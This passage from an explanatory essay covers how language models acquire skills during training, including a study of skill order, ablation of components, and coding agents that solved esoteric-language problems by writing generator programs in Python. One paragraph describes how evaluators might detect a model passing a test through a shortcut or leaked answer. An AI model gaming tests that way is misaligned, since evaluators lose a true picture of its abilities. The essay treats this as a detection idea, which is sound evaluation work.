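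Studying training can also help connect a skill with the parts of a network that produce it. Trott and a co-author looked at how models distinguish the meaning of "lamb" in "marinated lamb" from its meaning in "friendly lamb". In a small model, certain components began to pick out the helpful word ("marinated" or "friendly") at about the time the model started to distinguish the meanings. Disabling those components made the model worse at the task, but only at stages of training after it had begun to learn the task. In larger models, other components seemed to do some of the same work, so disabling a few had less effect. Trott doesn't think training history alone can settle what a model can do. He sees it as one kind of evidence, to be combined with evidence from behaviour and internal mechanisms.

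In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (April 2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues provide evidence that models acquire skills in a fairly regular order. They followed models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, through up to a trillion tokens of training. At about 20 points during training, they tested the models on 91 small tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combined simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a skill as acquired when accuracy first passed a fixed level, such as 80%.

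Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came late. The orders in which any two models acquired skills had an average rank correlation of 0.81 (range 0.64 to 0.93), even though the model families had trained on different data. Part of this correlation may reflect agreement about which tasks were too hard, since the researchers placed all the skills a model never acquired together at the end of its order. The correlation also fell substantially when they defined acquisition relative to each model's own best score instead of by a fixed score. The fixed score is probably the better measure of when a skill becomes usable, because a weak model that never gets beyond 10% on a task can reach most of that best score early.

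An evaluator could use this regularity to spot suspicious results. If a model passes a test of a skill that usually appears late in training but lacks the simpler skills it seems to require, the model is more likely to have used a shortcut or a leaked answer. This would be only a hint, because the order has exceptions. In 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues report, the combined skill appeared no earlier than its components. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in 3 before both. Those 3 all involved finding the first letter of a word.

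Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task would develop during training. They used the learning curves of other tasks that produced similar activity inside the model, and these curves explained about 68% to 84% of the variation on average. But they measured that activity on prompts the model had answered correctly. The method can therefore help reconstruct when a model acquired a skill, but only after someone has tested the model and found that it has the skill.

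### Combined skills and unpublished data

Predictions from training data can fail when a model combines skills in unexpected ways. In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested six coding agents on four of the esoteric languages. According to Vaughan (2026), in *Frontier Agents and Metaprogramming*, leading agents wrote Python programs to generate the unfamiliar code instead of writing it directly. In a second post, Vaughan (2026) reports a gap of 88.4 percentage points between the strongest agent and the weakest, so the strongest must have solved at least 88.4% of the problems. The same agents were only 6.6 points apart on SWE-bench Verified.

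The agents had tools and up to three attempts at each problem, so these results aren't directly comparable with the earlier scores of 0% to 11%. But anyone who inferred from the shortage of Brainfuck programs that AI systems couldn't solve Brainfuck problems would have been wrong about the best agents. Their success is easy to explain afterwards, since language models are trained on a great deal of Python, but predicting it would have required thinking of the indirect route in advance. Filtered models present the same difficulty, because a developer can list the documents that a filter removed but not every way of combining the ones that remain.

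The other limit is access to training data. Sharma and Chopra couldn't see what the leading models had trained on, so they counted public projects. McCoy and colleagues used a public collection of web text to estimate how common each cipher was. These substitutes work for large differences, such as the one between shifts of 13 and 12, but they can't show whether a company wrote thousands of extra cipher exercises for its next model. Liu and colleagues could study the order in which models learn skills only because developers had published copies saved during training, and the largest of those models had 13 billion weights. If a developer says it filtered out a subject but publishes neither the filter nor the data, outsiders can't tell how much to rely on the claim, and they have to test the model as thoroughly as an unfiltered one.
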